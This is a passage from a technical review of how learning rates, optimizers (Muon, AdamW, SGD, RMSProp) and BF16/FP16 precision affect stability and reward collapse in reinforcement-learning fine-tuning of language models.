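The learning rate alone causes this failure, because the optimizer, the reward and the model are the same in all of a given method's rows. The threshold probably depends on the KL penalty and the clipping, which the team did not vary. A stronger KL penalty might make 5e-6 usable.

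None of the failed runs learned and then collapsed. At 1e-5, average success over the whole run was also practically zero, so it never rose. At 3e-5, the model stopped issuing valid commands. At 5e-6 under GiGPO, success averaged 0.025 over the whole run and 0.073 late in the run, so those runs were learning slowly. Too high a learning rate can therefore keep a policy from learning or destroy the abilities it started with. These runs do not show whether it also causes collapse after hundreds of good updates.

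At a learning rate of 1e-5, AdamW scored zero and Muon did well, so comparing them only at that rate would have made AdamW look unstable in reinforcement learning.

### Matching the size of the steps

Muon's rates of 1e-5 and 3e-5 are ten and thirty times AdamW's, but its steps are not. Since Muon sets all singular values to about 1, the squared entries of its unscaled update sum to the smaller of the matrix's two dimensions. The version that Ruan and colleagues used multiplies the update by √max(1, d_out/d_in), where d_in and d_out are the numbers of inputs and outputs. The average squared entry then comes to 1/d_in for a matrix of any shape:

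Muon's update RMS = η / √d_in

Most hidden matrices in the smallest model have 896 inputs, and at a learning rate of 3e-5 their update RMS is 1.00e-6. One matrix in each layer has 4,864 inputs, so its update RMS is 0.43e-6.

For AdamW, Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*, use this approximation:

AdamW's update RMS ≈ η √((1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁))

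With β₁ = 0.9, the factor is 0.23, the same as for pure noise in the earlier diagonal example. A learning rate of 1e-6 should therefore move the weights by 0.23 millionths per step, and Ruan and colleagues measured 0.226.

They then ran a control in which Muon's steps were about as large as AdamW's. They switched to Moonlight's scale factor, 0.2 times the square root of each matrix's longer side, and a learning rate of 1e-6. The table shows the hidden matrices' update RMS over the first five updates, and late success after full training under GiGPO.

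| Run | Update RMS, in millionths | Relative to AdamW | Late success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, 1e-6 | 0.226 | 1 | 0.384 |
| Muon, 3e-5 | 0.798 | 3.53 | 0.656 |
| Step-matched Muon | 0.181 | 0.80 | 0.255 |

Muon lost its whole advantage when its steps were made slightly smaller than AdamW's. Ruan and colleagues conclude that the larger step is an important part of Muon's gain. They add that this control also changes how much each layer moves relative to the others, so it cannot isolate the effect of treating all directions equally. By the formulas above, the control divides the step by five in matrices with 896 inputs but only by about two in those with 4,864.

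The control is also a single comparison without a confidence interval. The difference between Muon and AdamW under GiGPO had a standard deviation of about 0.16 across seeds, so the drop from 0.656 to 0.255 is probably real, but the gap between 0.255 and AdamW's 0.384 could be chance.

The five-seed results also allow a second comparison, at nearly equal step sizes. Muon's step is proportional to its learning rate, so at 1e-5 it was a third of the 0.798 millionths at 3e-5, or 0.27 millionths. This is only 18% larger than AdamW's step, and the proportions between layers were the same as at 3e-5. At this step size, Muon beat AdamW under GRPO and GraphGPO and roughly tied with it under GiGPO. Tripling the learning rate helped a lot under GiGPO, where the team ran its control, but made almost no difference to late success under the other two methods. The larger step therefore explains Muon's gain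 under GiGPO much better than its gains under GRPO and GraphGPO.

### Does Muon tolerate larger steps?

The data from Ruan and colleagues don't fully support their claim that Muon stays stable at step sizes where AdamW becomes unreliable. Muon's step was 3.53 times as large as AdamW's at a learning rate of 1e-6, so if AdamW's step grows in proportion to its learning rate, it would match Muon's at 3.53e-6. That rate lies between 3e-6, where AdamW still works in some runs, and 5e-6, where it mostly fails. Over a full training run the measured ratio was 4.0, which puts the matching rate at 4e-6, still between the two. Nobody ran AdamW at a matching rate or raised Muon's rate until it failed.

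On the smallest model, Muon looks more dependable at roughly this step size. Adding Muon's average gain under GiGPO to AdamW's average gives Muon a late success of about 0.58, compared with 0.282 for AdamW at 3e-6. On the 3-billion-parameter model, AdamW at 3e-6 did just as well as Muon.

The comparison is also uneven for the parameters that Muon does not update. In the Muon runs, these parameters, which include the embeddings, kept a learning rate of 1e-6. If the AdamW sweep raised the rate for the whole model, as such sweeps normally do, their rate was up to thirty times higher than in the Muon runs, and AdamW's failures could have started in these parameters. Keeping them at 1e-6 while raising AdamW's rate only for the hidden matrices would test this.

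Experiments on mathematics give better evidence that Muon can take larger steps. Zhao and colleagues used GRPO to train several models on competition-style problems and searched for the best learning rate separately for each optimizer. The best Muon rate was two to four times the best AdamW rate for every starting model. They used Moonlight's scale factor, so the two optimizers should have taken nearly equal steps at equal rates, and the measured steps were close. For Qwen3-1.7B, the best Muon run moved the weights by about 1.0 millionths per step and the best AdamW run by 0.30 millionths, a ratio of 3.4.

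This may be because Muon spread its changes over hundreds of directions in that model, while AdamW concentrated them in a few. In their measurements, Muon changed the hidden matrices 3.6 times as much as AdamW in total, but its largest change along any single direction was smaller (0.009 compared with 0.015). At the same learning rate, AdamW also moved the policy further from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence. Two updates with the same RMS can thus affect the answers quite differently. Step-matched Muon may have learned slowly on ALFWorld because its steps changed the policy too little.

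### Why did Muon fail on mathematics?

Fan and colleagues blamed noise for the collapse on mathematics problems. Zhao and colleagues' results also narrow down the reasons for that collapse. They trained the same two Qwen3 models, and Muon did as well as AdamW. On MATH-500, the 1.7B model's accuracy rose from 51.2% to 77.8% with AdamW and to 78.2% with Muon. On OlympiadBench, a harder set of competition problems, it rose from 18.7% to 40.6% with AdamW and to 43.1% with Muon. These are averages over three seeds with standard deviations of at most about two points, so the optimizers are practically tied. The 4B model's results were similar.

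Muon can learn mathematics under GRPO with the same models that collapsed in the earlier runs, so neither mathematics nor model size can fully explain those collapses. The starting model could still have contributed to Chen and colleagues' weak results with Muon, which came from the base versions of Qwen3.

**Noise.** Zhao and colleagues computed each update from 1,024 answers with one score each, as Fan and colleagues did on MATH. Muon enlarged the weak directions in both experiments, but the policy collapsed in only one. Ruan and colleagues saw the same flattening of the singular values in a 1.5B run under GRPO, where Muon again learned better than AdamW.

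A simple model from their appendix shows why noise alone may do little harm. Suppose that a direction in the gradient has a true signal s and random noise with standard deviation σ. Muon moves one unit along this direction, forwards or backwards depending on the sign of the noisy estimate. The expected progress is:

s · [2Φ(s/σ) − 1]

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. If the signal is as strong as the noise, Muon makes 68% of the progress it would make without noise. If the signal is a tenth as strong as the noise, it makes 8%. Expected progress in weak directions is small but never negative, so noise wastes most of the movement there without systematically pointing it the wrong way. The wasted movement would damage the policy only if it were also large, so the step size again matters.

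If noise were the main problem, Muon should gain more from clearer credit than AdamW does. Ruan and colleagues tested this with three pairs of GiGPO runs, with and without the comparison of individual commands. Muon's lead over AdamW was 0.255 with the comparison and 0.220 without it in the first pair, 0.031 and 0.018 in the second, and 0.272 and −0.009 in the third. Only the third pair clearly fits the prediction.

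**Step size.** The scale factor in Fan and colleagues' Muon runs is unknown, and the candidates put their update RMS between 0.022 and 2 millionths. Zhao and colleagues' successful run on the 1.7B model took steps of 1.0 millionths. If Fan and colleagues used no factor or Moonlight's, their steps were smaller than steps known to work, so an excessive step cannot explain the collapse. It could explain the collapse only if they used the largest factor. Even then, their steps would be just twice the size of those that worked best for Zhao and colleagues, which seems a small difference to separate good learning from zero accuracy.

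The KL penalty may have protected the runs in Ruan and colleagues' main GRPO comparison, where Muon's policy drifted further than AdamW's. The penalty doesn't need to be strong, however, because Zhao and colleagues set its coefficient to 0.001, a tenth of the value on ALFWorld. Neither team tested Muon without the penalty.

Muon needs the whole matrix to compute its singular directions, but training software often splits large matrices across processors. Running Muon separately on the pieces would produce a different update, so Ruan and colleagues kept each matrix whole during the optimizer step. There is no evidence that this error affected the failed runs, but Fan and colleagues' success with Muon on robot control rules it out only if the same code handled both kinds of training.

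Running Zhao and colleagues' Muon code with the problems and training settings that Fan and colleagues used, at the same measured update RMS, would show whether the collapse comes from the settings or the implementation.

### The optimizer used in pretraining

Another possible cause is the change of optimizer between pretraining and fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues describe the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families as pretrained with AdamW, and switching to Muon might disturb what those models have learned. This cannot explain why Muon worked on ALFWorld and failed on mathematics, because both involved the switch. The switch could still make Muon more fragile in general.

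Most of the evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* reports that switching to Muon disrupts pretrained knowledge, and that stronger updates disrupt it more. The gap between the optimizers shrank with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices.

Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, pretrained the small GPT-2 model once with each optimizer, then fine-tuned both versions on mathematics, instructions and code. On every dataset, keeping the pretraining optimizer gave the best balance between learning the new task and retaining earlier knowledge. They attribute this to differences in the pretrained models. AdamW produces sparser activations (fewer of a layer's inputs are large at once), and updates from the optimizer used in pretraining suit the resulting structure better.

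Zhao and colleagues looked for the same effect with more care over learning rates. They pretrained 1.2B models with seven mixtures of AdamW and Muon, from all AdamW to all Muon, and fine-tuned each with the same seven mixtures. They then separated the benefit of matching from the general quality of each optimizer:

γᵢⱼ = Xᵢⱼ − X̄ᵢ − X̄ⱼ + μ

Xᵢⱼ is the benchmark score for pretraining mixture i and fine-tuning mixture j, X̄ᵢ and X̄ⱼ are the averages for those mixtures, and μ is the overall average. If matching helped, γ would be clearly positive where the two mixtures agree. It was −0.2 points for AdamW followed by AdamW and +0.2 for Muon followed by Muon, both about the size of random variation. Matching did reduce forgetting of the pretraining data. When the team continued pretraining on the original data instead, matching seemed to help when all combinations shared a learning rate, but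 the benefit disappeared once each had its own.

In their longer pretraining runs, which used eight times as much data, fine-tuning with Muon instead of AdamW raised the Muon-pretrained model's average score from 24.7 to 27.6 but left the AdamW-pretrained model's almost unchanged, at 21.9 compared with 22.0. Using the same optimizer for pretraining and fine-tuning seems to matter more here than in the shorter runs, although the AdamW-pretrained model lost almost nothing by switching. Li and colleagues also found that the better pretraining optimizer depends on the amount of data. Models pretrained with Muon fine-tuned better with less pretraining data, but those pretrained with AdamW overtook them once there was enough.

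The mismatch between pretraining and fine-tuning optimizers made no visible difference in reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues applied GRPO to the two models with the longer pretraining. The AdamW-pretrained model reached 7.6% on MATH-500 with AdamW and 8.0% with Muon, while the Muon-pretrained model reached 11.3% with both. These models are weak, and all four scores changed little from the starting models, but the Qwen3 results are also evidence against a large penalty.

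A learning rate that works for Muon in supervised fine-tuning is a poor guide to the rate it needs in reinforcement learning. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), Muon reached its lowest loss at about a third of AdamW's best rate, but in Zhao and colleagues' GRPO runs it needed a higher rate than AdamW.

### Muon in larger training runs

Ruan and colleagues cite Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, and Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-3 as examples of Muon-pretrained models that later went through reinforcement learning. These models show that Muon pretraining does not prevent successful reinforcement learning. Ruan and colleagues do not say which optimizer was used for the reinforcement learning itself, so the examples are not evidence for using Muon at that stage.

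NVIDIA's *Muon Optimizer*, a guide to the company's NeMo RL training software, describes Muon support as experimental and reports minor improvements on models pretrained with Adam. One comparison trains Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The guide shows only reward and accuracy curves for it, with no numerical results or repeated seeds. The curves support the claim that Muon can work at this size but give little evidence of how much it helps. NVIDIA expects the largest benefit when developers use Muon for both pretraining and post-training.

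## Plain gradient descent in place of AdamW

Plain SGD doesn't rescale the gradient as AdamW and Muon do, and researchers have long considered it a poor choice for training large language models. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues found in *Do We Need Adam?* (ICML 2026) that it works about as well as AdamW in RLVR. It also needs less memory, 15.7 GB less for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Researchers studying collapse can use SGD to check whether AdamW's scaling and momentum are necessary or harmful.

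### Scores with four optimizers

The team trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly with GRPO. They set the learning rate to 1e-6 for AdamW and 0.1 for SGD, and the KL coefficient to 0.001. The mathematics runs lasted about 270 steps.

They also tested two optimizers that each keep one part of AdamW. SGD with momentum accumulates past gradients but does not rescale them. RMSProp divides each gradient by √v, as AdamW does, but has no momentum. The table gives average percentage scores on six mathematics and science benchmarks, with answers limited to about 3,000 or 8,000 tokens.

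| Model and answer limit | AdamW | SGD | SGD with momentum | RMSProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 3K | 55.6 | 55.8 | 47.1 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, 8K | 69.5 | 70.0 | 67.3 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 3K | 46.0 | 48.6 | 48.9 | 46.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 8K | 58.2 | 56.8 | 57.7 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 3K | 29.2 | 29.4 | 27.4 | 29.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 8K | 27.6 | 29.6 | 27.9 | 28.4 |

SGD scored higher than AdamW in five of the six rows, but usually by very little. Mukherjee and colleagues don't report the number of seeds or any spread in the scores. Two of the six benchmarks are AIME competitions with 30 questions each, so one more correct answer on either raises the six-benchmark average by about 0.6 points. In three rows, SGD's lead is no larger than that. The table is much stronger evidence that SGD matches AdamW than that SGD beats it.

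SGD had a clearer lead in programming. On four code benchmarks, Qwen3-1.7B's first-attempt success rate was 8.7 percentage points higher after training with SGD than with AdamW. With ten attempts per problem, the lead shrank to 1.6 points. Both models could therefore solve nearly the same problems, but the SGD model solved them more reliably.

A longer, 500-step run used RLVE, a collection of tasks that get harder as the model improves. AdamW finished slightly ahead of SGD, 64.5% to 63.0%, with answers of up to 16,000 tokens. Mukherjee and colleagues also describe the two optimizers as comparable under PPO, although on AMC, a set of competition problems, the 1.7B model scored 37.4% with SGD and 43.4% with AdamW.

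### The learning rate at which SGD crashed

SGD's learning rate was 100,000 times AdamW's because gradients in RLVR are tiny. AdamW's effective learning rate for a weight is η/√v, where √v reflects the size of the weight's recent gradients. At step 50 of a programming run with η = 1e-6, Mukherjee and colleagues found that most effective rates were between 1 and 10, which puts √v between 1e-7 and 1e-6. With a learning rate of 0.1, SGD turns gradients of that size into steps of 1e-8 to 1e-7. AdamW's typical step at η = 1e-6 is about 2.3e-7, so most weights moved less under SGD despite its higher learning rate.

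The team tried five SGD learning rates on Qwen3-8B, from 0.001 to 10. Rates of 0.1 and 1 led to similar final rewards, 0.01 led to a lower one, and the run at 10 crashed, so SGD can fail too. If gradients in that run were about as large as in the programming run, a learning rate of 10 would have produced steps of 1 to 10 millionths. AdamW failed on household tasks at learning rates of 5e-6 to 1e-5, or about 1 to 2 millionths per step. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) likewise reports that GRPO runs with Adam became unstable above a learning rate of about 5e-6. Both optimizers seem to fail at broadly similar step sizes, though the comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ.

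The sweep also helps explain Chen and colleagues' poor results with SGD on mathematics. Their highest learning rate, 2e-5, was 5,000 times lower than the rate that worked here, so their SGD runs probably left the models almost unchanged. Their Muon runs scored about the same, which makes it more likely that those runs also failed to learn.

A policy can evidently learn from rewards without AdamW's adaptive scaling. But this doesn't show that AdamW causes collapse, because the AdamW runs in the comparison also learned. A useful test would be to take a setting where reward reliably collapses under AdamW and switch to SGD with steps of the same size.

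### Does AdamW's extra machinery help?

Dividing by √v matters only if √v differs between weights, because dividing every update by the same number is equivalent to changing the global learning rate. Mukherjee and colleagues recorded √v at step 50 of two Qwen3-1.7B training runs, one using supervised fine-tuning and the other RLVR. Its standard deviation across weights was 5.11 millionths in supervised fine-tuning and 0.229 millionths in RLVR, 22 times smaller. They take this as a sign that adaptive scaling has less effect in RLVR.

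The absolute spread is a poor measure of this. If every gradient became 22 times smaller, the standard deviation would also fall by a factor of 22, but AdamW would still adjust the weights relative to one another exactly as before. The relative spread is the relevant measure, and it was still large. The effective learning rates in the programming run varied by a factor of 1,000, from about 0.1 to 100. The successful SGD runs are much better evidence against the need for adaptive scaling.

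Momentum should help when past gradients point in roughly the same direction as the current one. The team measured this agreement with the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. At step 50 it was 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning and −0.007 in RLVR. They argue that in RLVR the policy generates its own training data, so each update changes the problem and makes old gradients outdated.

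Noise alone could produce the same result. Suppose that the average gradient never changes and has length 1, while each batch adds random noise of length 10. With β₁ = 0.9, momentum averages the noise down to a squared length of 100/19 = 5.3. The cosine between the momentum and a new gradient is then about

1 / (√(1 + 100) × √(1 + 5.3)) = 0.04

With a signal-to-noise ratio of 1/1,000 instead of 1/100, it is 0.004. Fan and colleagues found a low signal-to-noise ratio under GRPO. To separate the two explanations, someone could freeze the policy and compare gradients from two fresh batches. If those gradients also had a cosine near zero, the poor agreement could occur without a changing policy.

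Two optimizers that fall between plain gradient descent and AdamW allow a direct test of AdamW's components. RMSProp, which drops momentum, beat AdamW in all six rows of the table, by 0.3 to 1.9 points. The team chose the better of two learning rates for RMSProp but tried only one for AdamW, so RMSProp's advantage may come from tuning. The result still suggests that RLVR can do without momentum.

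Adding momentum to SGD lowered the scores of both 8B models and slightly raised those of the 1.7B model. The largest drop, from 55.8 to 47.1 on Qwen3-8B, came almost entirely from the two AIME competitions. On the 2024 competition, accuracy fell from 56.7% to 23.3%. With the longer answer limit, however, the momentum-trained model reached 60.0%, close to plain SGD's 63.3%. It may still have been able to solve the problems but written longer answers that did not fit within 3,000 tokens.

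Momentum with a coefficient of 0.9 also makes SGD's steps up to ten times as long if successive gradients point in the same direction, and about 2.3 times as long if they are unrelated. Mukherjee and colleagues tried three learning rates for this optimizer, spaced a factor of ten apart, which may have been too coarse a search to find the best one.

### How few weights change

SGD appeared to change very few of the model's weights. Mukherjee and colleagues report a range of 0.02% to 0.46% across their experiments in the main text, but in the abstract they report fewer than 0.02%, over 1,000 times fewer than with AdamW. The abstract's figure fits the most extreme case, Qwen3-8B on mathematics, where SGD changed about 0.01% of the weights and AdamW changed 8.7%. In the longer RLVE run, SGD changed 0.16% and AdamW changed 13.3%, only about 80 times as many.

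These counts exclude changes smaller than 1e-5, or 10 millionths. A weight that moves 0.01 to 0.1 millionths per step will be at most 2.7 to 27 millionths from its starting value after 270 steps, even if every step goes in the same direction. If the directions are random, the distance is about 0.2 to 1.6 millionths. Most weights could therefore move at every step and still count as unchanged.

Low precision also hides small weight changes. Training software commonly keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights but converts it to bfloat16 (bf16), a 16-bit format, to run the model. For weights near 0.02, neighbouring bf16 values are about 122 millionths apart. A weight that starts on one of these values must move about 61 millionths before it rounds to the next, which would take AdamW about 265 typical steps in the same direction.

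Miahi and Belilovsky measured this effect in GRPO runs with Adam on five models. About 99% of the weights had non-zero gradients, but about 99% were unchanged after each step once converted to bf16. They also cite earlier work in which training entirely in 32-bit precision removed this sparsity.

The hidden changes can greatly affect accuracy. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, applied a single AdamW update to Qwen3-1.7B and tested it on 64 logic puzzles. Accuracy rose from 17% to 84% with answers sampled from the 32-bit weights. The bf16 copy remained at 19% over three updates, so a count based on that copy would have missed almost everything the model had learned.

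Some of the difference between training methods remains after accounting for rounding. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) used a test designed for bf16 and found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with typically 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. This shows that reinforcement learning makes smaller changes, but not that it leaves most of the 32-bit weights unchanged.

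The claim that SGD changes only a tiny fraction of the weights is therefore unproven, and the step sizes make it unlikely. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity partly to rounding. Their memory calculation includes 32-bit master weights, so small changes could still accumulate there without appearing in the bf16 weights. Software that updates bf16 weights directly would lose many of those changes, and *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) finds that such training needs higher learning rates. Comparing the 32-bit weights before and after an SGD run would show how many of them changed.

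In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026), however, training a random 1% of the parameters matched or exceeded full RLVR fine-tuning on three models and two kinds of task. Different random selections all worked, even though they shared almost no parameters.

### Multiplying the rewards

Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* that under AdamW, the scale of the reward often makes no difference to GRPO and its variants, even though developers of reinforcement learning systems often treat it as an important setting.

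Suppose a correct answer earns 100 points instead of 1. The difference between each score and the group average becomes 100 times larger, and so does the gradient. AdamW divides m by √v, and both grow by the same factor, so the factor cancels. The original GRPO removes the factor earlier, when it divides by the standard deviation of the scores. The result about AdamW therefore matters mainly for variants that omit this division, such as Dr. GRPO.

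SGD has no such protection. In a variant without the division, multiplying the rewards by 100 would turn a learning rate of 0.1 into an effective rate of 10, at which Qwen3-8B crashed.

Reward scale still matters under AdamW if the loss includes a KL penalty and the advantages are not standardised, because larger rewards make the penalty relatively weaker. Multiplying all rewards by 100 then has the same effect as dividing the KL coefficient by 100.

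The other limit is ε, the tiny constant that AdamW adds to √v to avoid dividing by zero. PyTorch's default is 1e-8, which is small compared with the typical √v of 1e-7 to 1e-6 in Mukherjee and colleagues' run. Fontana and colleagues note that some reinforcement learning software uses 1e-5. That is 10 to 100 times larger than a typical √v, so AdamW would divide most gradients by nearly the same number. At a learning rate of 1e-6, it would behave much like SGD with momentum and a learning rate of 1e-6 / 1e-5 = 0.1. Papers often omit ε, so two AdamW runs may differ more than their reported settings suggest.

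### Momentum past the clipping limit

Fontana and colleagues also show that momentum can carry a token's probability past GRPO's clipping limit when the optimizer uses the same batch several times. Clipping removes the token's gradient, but AdamW's momentum still includes the earlier gradients.

Take a token from a correct answer, with an upper limit of 1.2 on the importance ratio. Assume that one weight controls its probability, that the gradient has been 1 for a long time, and that each full AdamW step raises the ratio by 0.05. Both m and v are then 1. The latest step has taken the ratio from 1.16 to 1.21, so the gradient is now zero. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, the next two updates on the same batch are:

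1. m = 0.9 and √v = 0.9995. The step is 90% of its former length, and the ratio rises to about 1.255.
2. m = 0.81 and √v = 0.999. The step is 81% of its former length, and the ratio rises to about 1.296.

Plain SGD would have left the ratio at 1.21. With AdamW, the ratio would approach 1.66 if the software kept reusing the batch. A lower β₂ makes the overshoot worse because √v shrinks faster. With β₂ = 0.95, the fifth update after clipping is about two thirds of the original length. SGD with momentum also overshoots, and its fifth update is 59% of the original length.

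In a real model, thousands of tokens share each weight, so gradients from unclipped tokens may push a clipped token's probability back toward the clipping range or further outside it. The overshoot also requires several updates per batch, and DeepSeek's first GRPO run made only one. Fontana and colleagues suggest that clipping may be unnecessary, since GRPO can learn with one update per batch and no clipping.

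Their result is a mathematical derivation, and they report no run in which overshoot led to collapse. RMSProp would make a good comparison because it scales updates as AdamW does but has no momentum, the running average of past gradients. If reward collapsed under AdamW but not under RMSProp, with the same step size and the software reusing each batch in both runs, momentum would be a likely cause.

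## Rounding error between the sampling and training software

The software that samples answers and the software that trains on them compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, even when both hold the same weights. The optimizer comparisons so far have not accounted for this training-inference mismatch, which is now one of the most common explanations for reward collapse. Recent experiments have tested that explanation by eliminating the mismatch.

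### Why the same weights give different probabilities

Language models usually run in 16-bit number formats, which cannot represent most numbers exactly, so the software rounds constantly. Because of this rounding, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result. Between 256 and 512, for example, the common format BF16 can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 256, and adding a second 1 still gives 256, but adding the two 1s first and then 256 gives 258. Graphics processors usually add in a more precise format and round afterwards, which reduces these errors but does not eliminate them.

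The two programs add in different orders because they do different jobs. Sampling software such as vLLM is built to generate an answer quickly, one token at a time, while training software processes all the tokens of a finished answer in parallel. The programs often use different routines for the same operation, and even the same routine may split a sum differently when the batch size changes.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B. After the model began an answer with "The problem states", the sampling software continued with "that". Given the same weights and text, the training software assigned a 56% probability to a colon and a line break instead. Most other tokens in the sentence had nearly identical probabilities in both programs. In training runs with a smaller model, the average difference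 was also small, but the largest differences in log-probability were close to 1, meaning that one program gave a token about 2.7 times the probability that the other did.

### How the gradient becomes biased

Let π be the policy as the training software computes it, μ the policy as the sampling software computes it, and A(y) the advantage of an answer y. The gradient should average over answers from π, but the answers come from μ:

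Intended: E[ A(y) ∇log π(y) ], with y drawn from π

Computed: E[ A(y) ∇log π(y) ], with y drawn from μ

If μ produces an answer 1.5 times as often as π would, that answer has 1.5 times its proper influence on the gradient. A larger batch doesn't help, because it only brings the estimate closer to the wrong average. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, point out a second problem, which is that training improves π but users eventually see answers from μ.

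Small errors build up over a long answer, because the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Suppose that the two programs differ on each token by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. Over 8,000 tokens, the typical difference is:

0.01 × √8,000 ≈ 0.89, and e^0.89 ≈ 2.4

If the errors are independent and mostly cancel, the programs would typically disagree about the probability of the whole answer by a factor of about 2.4. An additional consistent error of 0.001 per token in one direction would add 8 to the total difference in log probability, which is a factor of about 3,000.

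### BF16 and FP16

A 16-bit floating-point number uses one bit for its sign and splits the other fifteen between the exponent, which sets the format's range, and the mantissa, which sets its precision.

| | BF16 | FP16 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent bits | 8 | 5 |
| Mantissa bits | 7 | 10 |
| Gap between 1 and the next number | 0.0078 | 0.00098 |
| Largest number | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 65,500 |
| Smallest positive number at full precision | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ |

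FP16 is eight times as precise as BF16. If the errors in the example were eight times smaller, the typical factor would fall from 2.4 to 1.12.

Developers adopted BF16 for pretraining because its wide range makes overflow and underflow rare. FP16 usually needs loss scaling. The software multiplies the loss by a large number so that small gradients don't round to zero, then divides the gradients by the same number before the update. If a gradient overflows, the software skips the update and reduces the multiplier.

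Qi and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning needs precision more than range, because pretraining has already settled how large the weights and activations are. They sampled answers from a model and recomputed the answers' probabilities with the training software. The mismatch in probability over whole answers was about 24 times smaller in FP16 than in BF16. The untrained model's accuracy was about the same in BF16, FP16 and the 32-bit format FP32, so more precise arithmetic alone doesn't make a model noticeably better at mathematics.

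### Training runs in both formats

For their main test, Qi and colleagues kept 1,460 MATH problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B solved in 20% to 80% of its attempts. They expected a sound training method to bring accuracy on these same problems close to 100%. Each round sampled eight answers to each of 64 questions and used them for four updates. They ran the test in two training frameworks, VeRL and Oat, to rule out a fault in one of them.

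| Method, in BF16 | Best training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 73% (VeRL), 84% (Oat) | Collapsed |
| GRPO with a capped correction for each token | 82% (VeRL), 88% (Oat) | Collapsed later |
| GRPO with a correction for each whole answer | 95% | Stable, but slow |

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), which uses one importance ratio for a whole answer, stayed stable longer than the token-level correction but also became unstable. In FP16, accuracy reached 99% and the differences between methods almost disappeared. A plain policy gradient in FP16 beat every method in BF16.

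The pattern held for other models. In BF16, OctoThinker-3B trained with GRPO became unstable after about 150 steps, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained with LoRA and the token-level correction collapsed after about 600. Both trained smoothly in FP16. For two larger models, with 14 and 30 billion parameters, rewards rose faster or reached higher levels in FP16.

*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found a benefit in agent training. It reports that using FP16 and fixing the rounding of log-probabilities together turned a falling policy entropy into a rising one on Qwen3-8B, though the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

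Besides changing the mismatch, switching from BF16 to FP16 lets more small updates through when the master weights are rounded. BF16 hides most of them, as in Gao and Gao's logic puzzles. *Closing the BF16–FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (Nazemi, Rybakov and colleagues, 2026) isolated this effect by making the sampling and training software agree exactly. BF16 still needed more steps than FP16 to reach the same reward, so some of FP16's faster learning has nothing to do with mismatch. After the first four updates, 1.16% of the weights had changed in BF16, compared with 9.21% in FP16.

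The proposed remedy is stochastic rounding. A weight that lies a quarter of the way from one BF16 number up to the next rounds up a quarter of the time, so on average the rounded weight equals the master weight. With this change, models with 1.5, 14 and 30 billion parameters learned as fast with BF16 as with FP16. Doubling the learning rate with BF16 had a similar effect on the smallest model, but at high rewards the policy then drifted about 1.5 times as far from its starting point.

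In a comparison that bears more directly on collapse, Qi and colleagues kept training in BF16 and made only the sampling software more precise. Training stayed stable for longer as sampling precision increased, and with FP32 sampling it didn't collapse. Training can therefore stay stable despite rounding in the training software. However, FP32 sampling was nearly three times slower. It may also have used unrounded weights, which would mean the comparison again changed two things at once.

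FP16's narrow range limits its use on the largest models. Qi and colleagues expected that such models might overflow, and Nazemi and colleagues ran into this when training Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on software engineering tasks. Updates overflowed frequently even with a loss multiplier of 1,024, far below the values common in pretraining, and each overflow wasted the rollouts for that update.

### Correcting for the mismatch

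Developers can reweight the samples instead of changing the number format. They multiply each sample's gradient by the mismatch ratio k = π/μ, computing both probabilities from the model weights that produced the sample. Samples that the sampling software produces too often then count for less.

The ratio can apply to single tokens or to whole answers. Ratios for single tokens leave some bias, because they don't correct for the preceding text also having come from μ. Ratios for whole answers remove the bias but vary enormously, because they multiply thousands of token ratios. Most methods therefore limit the ratio. Truncated importance sampling (TIS) caps it at a constant, often 2 or 3, and masked importance sampling (MIS) discards samples whose ratio exceeds the limit.

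Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, explain why a fixed cap treats tokens unevenly. Let p be a token's probability in the training software, and ε the difference between the two programs' log-odds for it. Then:

k = p + (1 − p) e^ε

With ε = 1, a token with p = 0.1 has a ratio of 2.55, while a token with p = 0.99 has a ratio of 1.02. A cap of 2 affects only the first token, although the programs disagree equally about both. They found that the size of ε hardly depended on p, so they set the cap at 1 + λ(1 − p), where λ is a constant, to make it take effect at the same level of disagreement for every probability. This method had the highest average score over five mathematics benchmarks on each of three models.

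They also show why developers don't simply use the exact ratio. On one trained model, rare extreme tokens made the theoretical bound on the gradient's squared error more than twenty times as large with the exact ratio as it was with no correction.

These corrections don't transfer reliably between set-ups. Token-level TIS only delayed collapse in Qi and colleagues' runs, but in the next experiment it was the only correction tested that prevented collapse.

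### Does training make the mismatch grow?

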